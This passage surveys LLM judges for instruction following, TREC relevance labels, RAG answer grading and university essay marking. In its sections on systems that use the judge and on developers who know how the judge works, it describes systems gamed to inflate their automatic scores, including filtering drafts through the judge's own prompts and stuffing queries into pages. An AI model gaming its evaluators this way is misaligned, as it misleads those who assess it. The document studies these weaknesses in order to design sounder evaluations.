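Both readings are defensible, so a stronger judge wouldn't necessarily have fixed the problem. The scoring instructions didn't define what counts as following such a short prompt. The researchers agreed well with one another on 30 shared examples, with an average kappa of 0.82 across all measures, probably because they shared an understanding that wasn't in the instructions.

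Macocco and colleagues write that agreement would be close to that on the other measures after accounting for this mismatch. The counts support this. The judge and the researchers gave the same score on 817 of 1,188 responses, or 69%. Counting all 176 disputed cases as agreement would raise this to 84%, about the same as for fluency. But 84% is an upper limit, because not all 176 cases followed the pattern. Reclassifying disagreements as agreement after seeing them also always raises the agreement rate.

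A fairer test would start by correcting the guideline. It could require a response to "Explain a belief" to name a specific belief and explain it, with a score of 1 for a response that only defines the word "belief". If the designer prefers, the guideline could accept definitions instead. The raters and the judge should then score new responses under the same revised guideline.

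## Comparing retrieval systems with LLM relevance labels

A test of search systems needs documents, queries, and labels recording how relevant each document is to each query. Researchers can reuse the labels for years to score new systems, so one wrong label can affect many later comparisons. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether an LLM judge can supply these labels.

### Pooling and nDCG

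Nobody can grade millions of documents for every query, so TREC's organisers use pooling. Each system submits a run, its ranked list of results for every query. The organisers merge the top results from the runs into a pool, and assessors grade only those documents. Documents outside the pool normally count as irrelevant, which can penalise a later system that finds relevant documents nobody has graded.

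Grading even a pool of documents takes a lot of work. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a TREC-8 search task, where 129 systems and 50 queries produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents. Grading it took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly 30 seconds and 17 cents per document.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) is a common way to turn the grades into a score. It gives a system credit for each relevant document, and more credit if the document is near the top of the list:

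DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order,

where i is the document's position. The grade at position 1 counts in full, the grade at position 2 is multiplied by 0.63, and the grade at position 3 by 0.5. Some versions use 2^grade − 1 instead of the grade, which gives the highest grades more weight. nDCG@10 uses only the first ten results.

Suppose the assessors give documents P, Q and R grades of 2, 1 and 0. System A returns them in the order P, R, Q, and system B returns Q, P, R. The table shows what happens if an LLM judge gives Q a 2 instead of a 1.

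| | System A (P, R, Q) | System B (Q, P, R) | Best possible DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCG, Q graded 1 | 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.50 | 1 + 1.26 + 0 = 2.26 | 2.63 |
| **nDCG, Q graded 1** | **0.95** | **0.86** | |
| DCG, Q graded 2 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.00 | 2 + 1.26 + 0 = 3.26 | 3.26 |
| **nDCG, Q graded 2** | **0.92** | **1.00** | |

Raising one document's label by one grade puts B ahead of A. A's nDCG falls even though its DCG rises, because the best possible DCG rises by a larger proportion.

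Researchers average each system's nDCG over all queries and rank the systems by that average. To test an LLM judge, they rank the systems once with human labels and once with the judge's labels, then compare the two rankings, usually with Kendall's tau.

### Comparing results side by side

Instead of grading documents, a person or an LLM can compare two systems' result lists, or two generated answers, and choose the better one. This can account for problems that document grades miss, such as ten results that all repeat the same fact. But each verdict applies only to the pair compared, so a new system needs new comparisons. With document grades, researchers can score a new system immediately if most of its results have already been graded.

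A judge can also compare two passages. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models chose between passages that assessors had placed in different relevance classes. On queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, the models changed their choice in 32–45% of comparisons when the order of the passages was reversed. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it agreed with the assessors in 85–93% of cases.

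The LLM labeling method that best matches human labels may not produce the system rankings closest to the human ones. *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which pairwise choices matched human labels most closely, but grading passages separately gave system rankings closer to the human ones.

### Can an LLM replace the assessors?

Faggioli and colleagues set out several ways to divide grading between people and LLMs. An assessor could grade alone, read LLM summaries of the documents, or check labels that an LLM had proposed. An LLM could also do all the grading. To test full LLM grading, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel documents from TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reports a tau of 0.86 between the resulting ranking of systems and the one based on human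 labels.

Faggioli and colleagues still argued against abandoning human labels. They warned that LLMs might have undiscovered biases and would be evaluating systems that were themselves built on LLMs. They also argued that people should decide what is useful because search engines exist to serve people. In one of their examples, the query is "do lemons cure cancer?" A document that recommends lemons matches the topic, but a trained assessor may reject it as false, and it was unclear whether an LLM would.

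In 2024, Shivani Upadhyay and other TREC researchers reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They tested UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the relevance assessor developed for Microsoft's Bing. UMBRELA has an LLM grade one passage at a time. The test used TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems search for passages and write answers based on them. The track had 301 queries, and the comparison covered 75 search runs. The ranking of runs from UMBRELA's labels had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from fully manual labels. Combining human and LLM work didn't bring the ranking any closer to the manual one. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace manual ones for measuring how well whole runs perform.

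There is a good case for this conclusion. The queries were new, so the LLM couldn't have seen human labels for them in training. Assessors had labeled only 27 of the queries, while an LLM can label all 301. With 301 similar queries, the random error from the choice of queries is about 3.3 times smaller than with 27. LLM labels on all 301 could therefore rank systems more accurately than perfect labels on 27, if the LLM's errors are small and consistent.

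Clarke and Dietz, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, disagreed. They pointed out that some of the 75 runs were much worse than the others, which made them easy to rank and raised the overall tau. Among the 20 best runs by human labels, tau was 0.51, so about 46 of the 190 pairs were in a different order under UMBRELA's labels. The run ranked first under UMBRELA's labels was fifth under human labels. The order of the best runs matters because researchers mostly use test collections to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

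The best runs are close together, and with 27 queries, even human labels can't order them precisely, so the low tau doesn't prove that UMBRELA is worse than another team of assessors would be. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that random error may explain some of the differences. A second set of human labels for the same queries would help show whether UMBRELA does as well as people, which would be the case if the two human rankings of the top 20 also had a tau of about 0.5.

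A high tau over all runs is also weak evidence because crude labels can produce one. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026), one baseline scored each passage by its text similarity to the query and converted the scores into grades using fixed proportions. These labels agreed poorly with the assessors' labels on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 and 0.25). Ranking the systems with them still gave a tau of 0.87 and 0.86, although tau fell to 0.70 on the 2021 track.

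### When search systems use the judge

A developer can use an LLM to grade a system's results and move the highest-graded passages to the top. If the organisers then score the system with a similar LLM, errors that the two LLMs share can raise the system's score. Faggioli and colleagues had warned about this circularity.

A University of Waterloo team showed that this could happen in practice by submitting a run designed to exploit automatic labels to the 2024 track. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and had LLMs compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under human ones.

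LLM grading can also improve a system. When the team re-ranked the track's baseline with another LLM prompt, it rose from ninth to fourth place under human labels. Developers therefore have a good reason to build LLM grading into their systems even if they don't intend to game the test.

To see what would happen if everyone did this, Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's labels to re-rank all the runs and then to score them. The table shows the tau with the human ranking before and after re-ranking.

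| Runs compared | Original runs | Re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Re-ranking raised the runs' scores under human labels, but it made UMBRELA a much worse judge of them. Each run listed its passages in the order of UMBRELA's grades, so its score depended only on which passages it had found. Twelve runs had an nDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68–0.72 under human labels.

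The simulation is close to a worst case because the runs used exactly the labels that later scored them, whereas a developer using a similar model would get similar but not identical labels. The negative tau among the top five runs rests on only ten pairs, so a value of −0.40 means that three pairs were in the right order and seven were not. The fall to 0.63 among the top 60 is much stronger evidence because it rests on 1,770 pairs.

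Ian Soboroff of NIST argued more generally against LLM labels in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2025), although he had co-written the UMBRELA study. Clarke and Dietz quote his view that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem", since both require a computer to predict which documents are relevant. If a judge is better at this than existing search systems, developers can build it into their systems. If a system then becomes better than the judge, the judge will mark some of the system's improvements as mistakes.

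This argument is weaker if the judge has information that the systems don't, such as a list of facts that a person expects to find. Human work on the list could then replace some of the document grading. Later TREC tracks moved partly in this direction.

### TREC 2025

The earlier example about sport, with its 0–4 scale based on subtopics, comes from the 2025 RAG track, which used longer queries than the 2024 track. LLMs drafted the lists of subtopics, and people reviewed and edited them. An ensemble of LLMs that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded passages using the same lists. People graded passages for 22 of the 105 queries.

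The organisers, Upadhyay and colleagues, conclude that the automatic labels could reliably replace human ones for comparing whole runs, but were less reliable on single queries. Their published scores support both sides of the dispute. By nDCG@30, the same ten runs rank highest under human and automatic labels, including the same first and second. But 11 of the 45 pairs among them are ordered differently, which gives a tau of 0.51. Much of this disagreement may not matter, because the runs in third to ninth place under human labels scored between 0.644 and 0.669. With 22 queries, such small differences are probably within the margin of error.

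The track also had a task in which participants submitted relevance labels and the organisers compared them with the assessors' grades. The best of the 36 submissions had "agreement fractions" of only 0.30–0.34. The fraction is probably the share of document pairs that the submission and the assessors put in the same order, not the share of passages given the same grade. Upadhyay and colleagues give no formula, but they describe counting pairwise agreements, ties and disagreements, and they report fractions even for submissions that didn't use the 0–4 scale.

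The numbers also fit this explanation better. GPT-4.1 had a fraction of 0.18 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.15. If 0.18 were raw agreement, chance agreement would have to be (0.18 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 3.5%, which would require GPT-4.1 and the assessors to have almost no grades in common. If the fraction refers to pairs, 0.34 doesn't mean that the judge was wrong on the other 66%, because some of those pairs were ties.

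Kappa, which is easier to interpret, was also low. The best submission, from GPT-OSS-120B with the subtopics in its prompt, had a kappa of 0.21. An ensemble submitted by the organisers had a kappa of 0.18, even though the ensemble labels used for scoring produced a ranking of whole runs similar to the assessors'.

Different instructions may explain some of the disagreement. The organisers' prompt told the judge to lower the grade by one if a passage contained some irrelevant material and by two if it contained a lot. The published description of the assessors' scale has no such deduction. The passage about sport as a mirror of society also contains an advertisement for an essay-writing service. The assessors gave it a 2, but a judge that followed the prompt exactly would have given it a 1.

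### Grading generated answers

An answer written by a RAG system needs different labels, because it may combine several passages and add claims of its own. TREC uses nuggets to measure whether the answer covers the important facts, and checks its citations to see whether the sources support it.

A nugget is a short fact that an answer might contain. A good answer must include the "vital" nuggets, while "okay" ones are useful but not essential. An assessor or a judge decides whether the answer fully supports each nugget, partly supports it or doesn't support it. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. In the example about sport, the answer fully supported the nugget about unequal pay for athletes but only partly supported those about national pride and business interests. With these three vital nuggets, it would score 1/3.

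Upadhyay and colleagues compared fully manual nugget grading with three more automated versions. Agreement with manual grading was highest when people had edited the nuggets and an LLM only matched them to the answers, and lowest when LLMs did everything. But the LLM, GPT-4.1, gave higher scores than the assessors to all 20 runs that the assessors had also matched by hand with the same nuggets. One run scored 0.37 with the assessors' matching and 0.50 with GPT-4.1's. These scores can help rank systems, but GPT-4.1 scores shouldn't be listed alongside assessors' scores.

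To check citations, an assessor compares each sentence with the first document it cites. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first sentence's citation partly supports it, the second's fully supports it, and the third has no citation. Precision is the total score divided by the number of citations, or 1.5/2 = 0.75 here. Recall is the total score divided by the number of sentences, or 1.5/3 = 0.5.

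An answer needs to score well on both nuggets and citations. Among the 20 runs with fully manual nugget scores, the run with the best citation support (0.84) had the lowest nugget score (0.06). Its answers made claims that their sources supported but left out most of what the reader needed.

LLM judges can also fill gaps in human labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a related track on writing reports from news in four languages. The track needed 25,032 citation labels, but an assignment error left 7,961 missing, so GPT-5 Mini supplied them. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs with human labels, its precision and recall were both about 81%. The coordinators found similar agreement when they checked a small sample of the assessors' labels, so the human labels may be noisy too.

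### When developers know how the judge works

A developer who knows which nuggets the judge will check for can build a system that writes its answers around them. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this would raise a system's scores on 19 report requests from TREC 2024. Assessors had written the nuggets for these requests without using an LLM. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each report covered the nuggets and whether its citations supported it.

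The researchers built a system called Crucible, which guesses what the nuggets are, finds passages about them and writes a cited report. They then gave it two kinds of inside information.

- **The judge's prompts:** Crucible ran its draft sentences through the judge's own citation check and dropped those that failed. Its citation score rose by 18–20%.
- **The nuggets:** Crucible used the assessors' nuggets instead of its own guesses. The share of nuggets it covered rose by 44–59%.

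With both, it reached scores of 0.97–0.99 on every measure.

The second result is unsurprising, because a system given the exact nuggets knows what it will be graded on. The practical concern is that systems might guess the nuggets. Crucible sometimes did. For example, it generated a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Guessing would probably be easier when an LLM drafts the nuggets and people only edit them, because a system using a similar LLM might come up with the same ones.

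It is less clear how much the reports improved. A few of the paper's own authors compared two reports on one topic, one written with both kinds of inside information and one without. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, though one found the citations in the first more faithful. This comparison is too small to settle the question, and the raters were judging their own team's work. In TREC 2025, the automatic judge gave the team's filtered reports citation scores of 0.97 to 0.99, while assessors in another track scored the team's methods between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, but the automatic scores may have hidden real differences between the methods.

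Dietz and colleagues recommend blind tests, in which developers submit systems without seeing the nuggets or the judge. This conflicts with the advice to publish the judge's prompt. One compromise is to publish the prompt with the results and write new, secret nuggets for the next test.

### Judges that overrate relevance

Yu and colleagues also had their four models grade single passages from 0 to 3. The table shows the results on the 2019 Deep Learning track.

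| Judge | Graded too high | Graded too low | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 8% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47% | 10% | 0.22 |

When the models graded passages only as relevant or not relevant, they overrated 19–38% of them, and kappa rose to 0.25–0.42. The probability a model assigned to its own grade didn't help identify errors, because it was about as high for wrong grades as for correct ones.

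The judges relied heavily on words from the query. For the query "do goldfish grow", the researchers took irrelevant passages and added one sentence at the start, which either answered the question without using the word "goldfish" or "grow" or just repeated the query. Across similar queries, most models gave the passages with a real answer only a 1 or a 2. Irrelevant passages with the query added often got a 3, especially from Gemma and less so from Mistral and Qwen. A website owner could exploit this by putting likely queries into a page.

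Much stronger judges still overrate passages, but by less. The four small models graded passages 0.46–0.90 points too high on average. In Agichtein and colleagues' tests on the 2019–2021 tracks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded passages 0.11–0.34 points too high when given one at a time.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found in *LLMs as Assessors* that some models labeled too many Wikipedia articles relevant, while larger and newer ones labeled too few. They also asked the models to mark the relevant parts of each article. The models' choices often differed from those of human assessors, particularly when only a short passage in a long article was relevant. A model can therefore label an article correctly but base that label on the wrong passage.

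Overrating doesn't necessarily change the ranking of systems. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four experts and three LLMs label legal documents in Brazilian Portuguese for 46 queries. The LLMs graded too high, and their kappa with the human labels was only 0.32–0.53. But when the researchers ranked 15 search systems by nDCG@10, tau between the rankings from LLM and human labels was often above 0.90. Some of the LLM rankings were closer to the combined human ranking than one expert's ranking was, even though that expert's labels had contributed to it.

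The LLM labels worked less well for precision and recall over the first ten results. These measures treat a document as either relevant or irrelevant, so a document the LLM overrates can count as much as an excellent one. nDCG gives more credit to higher grades, which may explain why it was less affected.

Results for one measure may not carry over to another. Fernandes and colleagues also had good results with mean reciprocal rank, which depends on the position of the first relevant document, but Dewan and colleagues did not. On a collection based on TREC 2023, their labels from Llama 3.3 70B ranked systems with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 by nDCG@10 but only 0.34 by mean reciprocal rank. Designers should test the judge with the measure they will report.

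### Using a few human labels per query

In a November 2026 study, Agichtein and colleagues proposed a compromise between human and automatic labeling. Their method, ExecJudges, uses an LLM to write small programs that grade the documents. Clarke, who co-wrote the 2024 reply, also worked on the study.

1. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the query and the assessors' guidelines and writes three separate Python programs.
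2. Each program checks whether a passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer and is mainly about the query.
3. A fixed formula turns these checks into a grade from 0 to 3.
4. The final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down.

For a query about when the Salvation Army was founded, one program checks for the organisation's name and for a sentence that contains both a word such as "founded" and one of two likely years. The programs are easy to inspect, but they can miss an answer that is worded differently. For a query about cold bridging in buildings, the assessors gave a 2 to a passage explaining that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. The programs gave it a 0 because it didn't contain an expected phrase such as "thermal bridge".

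Human labels for the query helped Claude write better programs. The table shows agreement with the assessors' grades, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. For the last column, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same 16 labels and graded the passages itself, up to 100 at a time.

| Deep Learning track | No labels | 4 labels | 16 labels | Sonnet 5.5, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
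| 2020 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 2021 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Sixteen labels raised alpha by 0.096 to 0.166, and the first four provided more than half of each gain. On Robust04, an older collection of long documents, the gain was only about 0.03, and Sonnet with the same labels did better than the programs.

The gains may be smaller in practice, since the researchers took equal numbers of passages from each grade, which was possible only because assessors had already graded the whole pool. When they used the top three results of a keyword search instead, alpha changed by at most 0.031. A designer could have a cheap judge predict the grades and then ask a person to label a few passages from each predicted grade, but the study didn't test this.

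With 16 labels, the programs ranked all the runs from 2019 to 2022 with a tau of 0.93–0.94. The best runs were again harder to order. Among the top ten in 2022, tau was 0.69 with the labels and 0.24 without them. The programs cost $0.17–0.49 per query to write and almost nothing to run on any number of documents. Having Sonnet grade the passages directly was cheaper for pools of fewer than about 200 to 350 documents.

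The programs also worked well for labeling passages missing from a pool. The researchers removed the grades of passages that only one group's runs had found and rescored those runs. Treating the passages as irrelevant changed the runs' nDCG@10 by 0.012–0.040 on average. Using the programs' labels reduced the change to less than 0.005, compared with 0.007–0.017 for Sonnet without human labels. A team testing a new system on an old collection can therefore keep the assessors' grades and use automatic labels only for ungraded documents.

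## Marking student essays

An essay mark depends on how a person applied general criteria to open-ended work, so a designer needs to know how people arrived at their marks before comparing an LLM judge's scores with them.

### How people arrive at a mark

A rubric lists what markers should reward and describes typical work at each grade. At the three universities that Corsi and colleagues studied, the criteria cover the use of sources, argument and critical analysis, and style and structure. Markers can give only certain marks on the 0–100 scale. In the upper second class (60–69), these are 62, 65 and 68.

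*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes how exam boards use exercises called standardisation to train markers to apply a mark scheme. Even trained markers find it harder to mark consistently when the task gives students more freedom.

In single marking, one person decides the mark. In double marking, two people mark the same work and then settle on one mark. If the double marking is blind, the second person doesn't see the first mark. In moderation, someone reviews the marking, usually on a sample of the work, and may adjust it.

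Corsi and colleagues cite older figures for how well UK markers agree. When two people marked the same psychology degree work, their marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units, and sometimes lower on optional ones. In a study of blind marking of university exam answers, the correlations were 0.47 to 0.72. Correlations from blind marking are the safer comparison for an LLM judge, because a second marker who can see the first mark may move towards it.

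Disagreement between markers limits how closely any judge's scores can correlate with theirs. If two markers make independent errors of the same size, a judge that scored every essay's true quality exactly would correlate with either marker at the square root of the correlation between the two markers. That is 0.69 if the markers correlate at 0.47, and 0.96 if they correlate at 0.93. A judge with a correlation of 0.67 could therefore be nearly perfect on one course and mediocre on another.

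Breaking a mark into rubric items doesn't always make people agree more. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used existing ratings of 631 short written responses by German university students to eight tasks in economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters had assessed each response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57–0.75 for the overall scores but only 0.23–0.64 for coherence. On one task, raters agreed barely better than chance (alpha 0.04) about whether a response reached a clear conclusion. Raters agreed much more on some factual items, with an alpha above 0.9 for several about medical treatments.

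### Essay scoring before LLMs

Automated essay scoring is much older than LLMs. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that predicted human scores from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems such as e-rater used more features and were trained on essays that people had already scored. They matched human scores well on the kinds of essay they were trained on, but often did worse on others. Critics worried that these systems rewarded length and unusual vocabulary instead of good arguments. Better students may well write longer essays, so a system that relies on length can agree with markers until students learn to pad their work. The designers of those systems could choose which features counted, but with an LLM, as Williamson points out, someone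 has to investigate what influences the mark.

### Three universities and 27 prompts

In March 2026, Corsi and colleagues ran an unusually thorough test of LLMs on university work. They used 153 of their 761 psychology assignments to choose prompts and kept the other 608 for the final test. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each assignment without seeing any graded examples, much as they would for a lecturer using a general-purpose model. The 27 prompts covered every combination of three choices:

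- **Rubric:** none, a short description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric.
- **Information about marks:** none, the share of assignments in each class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, consider each criterion first, or choose the degree class first.

For each model, the researchers chose the prompt with the smallest error across the three universities combined. The table shows the results on the 608 test assignments. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and rank correlation values are the best that any single model or combination achieved. The last two rows use a weighted average of the three models' marks.

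| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test assignments | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Best QWK | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
| Best rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Mean absolute error, in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |

The correlation at Cambridge is within the range for pairs of human markers, while the other two correlations are near or below the bottom of that range. No model was best at every university. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge (0.609) and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan (0.282).

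Manchester Metropolitan's marks were more spread out than Cambridge's, which gave the models more very good and very bad work to misjudge. But the mix of grades explained only about 12% of the difference in average error between the two universities. Even on work that human markers gave 60 to 69, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The models may have judged Manchester Metropolitan's assignments less well, or its human marks may have been less consistent. A second set of human marks would have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the study had only one human mark per assignment.

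### Marks squeezed towards 61

The models gave most work a mark close to their average of about 61. When human markers placed two assignments 10 marks apart, the models placed them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average.

| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or above | −11.9 |

The table somewhat overstates this compression. Essays with very high human marks are usually good, but some also had a generous marker, so a perfect judge would give the top group lower marks, on average, than people did. If 70% of the variance in human marks reflects real quality, a perfect judge would reduce a 10-mark gap to 7. The models' gap is only about 3, so most of the compression is probably real.

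Averaging the models hardly helped, because they made similar errors. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.90–0.93, so three models are equivalent to about 1.06 independent ones by the formula for panels. The averages beat the best single model's QWK by only about 0.01, which could easily be due to chance. Repeat runs wouldn't help much either, since the models gave the same degree class in all five runs for 87–99% of a sample of assignments.

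Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human marks. If a marker was too harsh on an essay, three accurate models would all seem too generous. Still, agreement between models is poor evidence that a mark is right, since the models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

A university couldn't use the models' stated confidence to decide which essays a person should recheck. Claude's confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors, while Gemini and GPT were slightly more confident when their errors were larger.

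### What the prompts changed

The choice of prompt mattered most for Gemini. Its root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across the 27 prompts. The range was 10.5–11.7 for Claude and 8.8–9.5 for GPT.

Compared with no rubric, the full rubric raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks and made almost no difference to the other two models. A marking scheme greatly reduced errors in grading mathematical proofs, but a scheme for a proof can award points for a particular step. The Cambridge criteria require "good knowledge" for an upper second and "reasonable competence" for a lower second. Human markers learn the difference partly by seeing marked essays, and the models were given none.

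Telling the models how many assignments fell in each class reduced the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It didn't make GPT more accurate, and it lowered GPT's marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 on average. The warning about bunched marks didn't improve any model overall and made Claude slightly worse.

The best prompt also differed between universities. The one chosen for Gemini ranked first of 27 at Manchester Metropolitan but 18th at Cambridge, where a prompt with the full rubric did best. Some of this difference is probably chance, because the Cambridge ranking used only 27 assignments. A department that tries many prompts on a few dozen essays may pick one that did best by chance.

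### Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

Corsi and colleagues tested whether the old worry about surface features applies to LLMs by measuring 33 properties of each assignment, including length, vocabulary, sentence structure and spelling errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these properties, and the models' averaged marks with 20. The properties, grouped into six components, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variance in the models' averaged marks, 32–37% in single models' marks and only 11.1% in human marks.

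This kind of gap would appear even if people and models valued the same things, because nothing about the writing can predict random differences between markers. The separate effects are more informative, and the table shows them as the marks each component added per unit.

| Component | Human marks | Averaged machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Length and information density | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Rich vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.73 |
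| Complex sentences | 0.01 | 0.34 |

Human marks also rose with length and rich vocabulary, by about as much as the machine marks did. But the machine marks were closer together, so the same increase had more effect on a student's rank under machine marking. Only the machine marks clearly rose with sentence complexity, though the 95% interval for the human effect runs from about −0.3 to 0.3, so human markers may reward complex sentences a little too. The machine marks correlated more strongly than the human marks with 29 of the 33 properties at Manchester Metropolitan, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

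### Why stretching the marks raises both QWK and the average error

Corsi and colleagues tested two ways to correct a judge's marks. One spreads out marks that are too close together, and the other, which is simpler, adds the same number of marks to every assignment. They calculated both corrections from the 153 assignments used to choose prompts and applied them to the other 608. These are the results for Claude.

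| Claude's marks | QWK | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| 3.9 marks added | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Stretched to match the human average and spread | 0.491 | 7.58 |

Adding marks improved both measures because Claude marked too low on average. Stretching raised QWK further but made the average error larger than it had been before any correction.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose human marks average 62 with a standard deviation of 10. The judge's marks also average 62, but their standard deviation is only 5, and their correlation with the human marks is r = 0.5. If s is the judge's spread divided by the human spread, then

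average squared gap = 10² × (1 + s² − 2rs),

QWK = 2rs / (1 + s²).

The average squared gap is smallest when s equals r, which is 0.5 here, so this judge's spread already minimises it. QWK is highest when s equals 1, which requires doubling each mark's distance from 62. Doubling raises the average squared gap from 75 to 100, but the gap expected by chance rises proportionally more, from 125 to 200, so QWK goes up. The correlation doesn't change, because stretching the marks enlarges the judge's errors along with the real differences between essays.

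The table shows how this affects students near 70, the boundary for a First, assuming the marks are normally distributed.

| | Before stretching | After stretching |
|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average error | 6.9 marks | 8.0 marks |
| Students who get a First from the judge | 5% | 21% |
| Chance of a First with a human mark of 72 | 10% | 36% |
| Chance of a First with a human mark of 65 | 5% | 23% |

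Before stretching, a student whose human mark is 72 will almost certainly miss out on a First. Stretching raises that student's chance of getting one, but it also raises the chance for a student whose human mark is 65. The judge now awards Firsts to 21% of students, the same share as the human markers, but only about 45% of those students also got a First from the human markers.

Neither QWK nor the average error shows how likely a student is to get the wrong degree class, so the designer should also publish a table of human classes against the judge's classes. Adding a constant is the safer of the two corrections, but it still raises marks that were already too high. The correction for Claude, for example, adds 3.9 marks even to failing work that Claude had overrated.

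### Exam datasets and classroom work

Agreement varies just as much in the wider literature. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of essay scoring with LLMs that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in the 38 studies for which they recorded it, and many results were below 0.70, a common target for automated scoring. In another 22 studies, correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Even within one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and dataset.

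The review does not calculate an overall average because the studies reported their results too differently, with some giving only their best result. It also provides little evidence about current models, since 32 of the studies used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5. Only seven studies were clearly about essays that test knowledge of a subject, while 55 were about language learning.

Agreement tended to be higher on public exam datasets than on ordinary classroom work. Li and colleagues noticed this pattern without testing it formally, but there are several likely reasons:

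- Exam essays are often short answers to the same few questions, and trained raters score them with a detailed rubric.
- The scale may have only a few grades, and the essays may range from very weak to excellent, which raises QWK.
- Many essays already have scores, so researchers can use some of them to train a model or as examples in a prompt.
- A model may have seen a public dataset, including its scores, during training.

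In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) show how well a prompted model can do under favourable conditions. They tested seven models on an email-writing task from an Advanced Placement exam in Chinese, with official guidelines for scoring from 0 to 6 and examples graded by a certified rater. GPT-4o's QWK was 0.86 with one human rater and 0.90 with the other, compared with 0.87 between the two raters. Gemini 1.5 reached only 0.44–0.46, and its scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.67 compared with 1.11 and 1.17 for the raters. The study used only 30 essays, so the exact values are uncertain.

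Short answers aren't necessarily easier than essays for a judge to mark. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which models scored schoolchildren's answers to the same ten questions, all from a public competition dataset. GPT-style models, which generate text one word at a time, agreed less with human scores than encoder models did. Encoder models read the whole answer at once, and researchers usually train them on scored answers. Agreement was also lower on reading questions than on science questions. How well human raters agreed on a question didn't predict how well the models did on it.

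Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of these effects but not their size. The estimated disadvantage of GPT-style models changed a lot with the statistical method, and in one version the data were compatible with no difference. The comparison also doesn't separate the type of model from how researchers used it. Many studies that used this dataset left out some of the ten questions or didn't report QWK, which may have hidden poor results.

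Fine-tuning a model on scored answers has a clear advantage because the model can learn how markers separate one score from the next on a particular question. It also takes a lot of resources. Hardy reports that the best systems combine several models and train them separately for every question. A lecturer with 40 essays on a new question has no comparable set of scored answers to train on.

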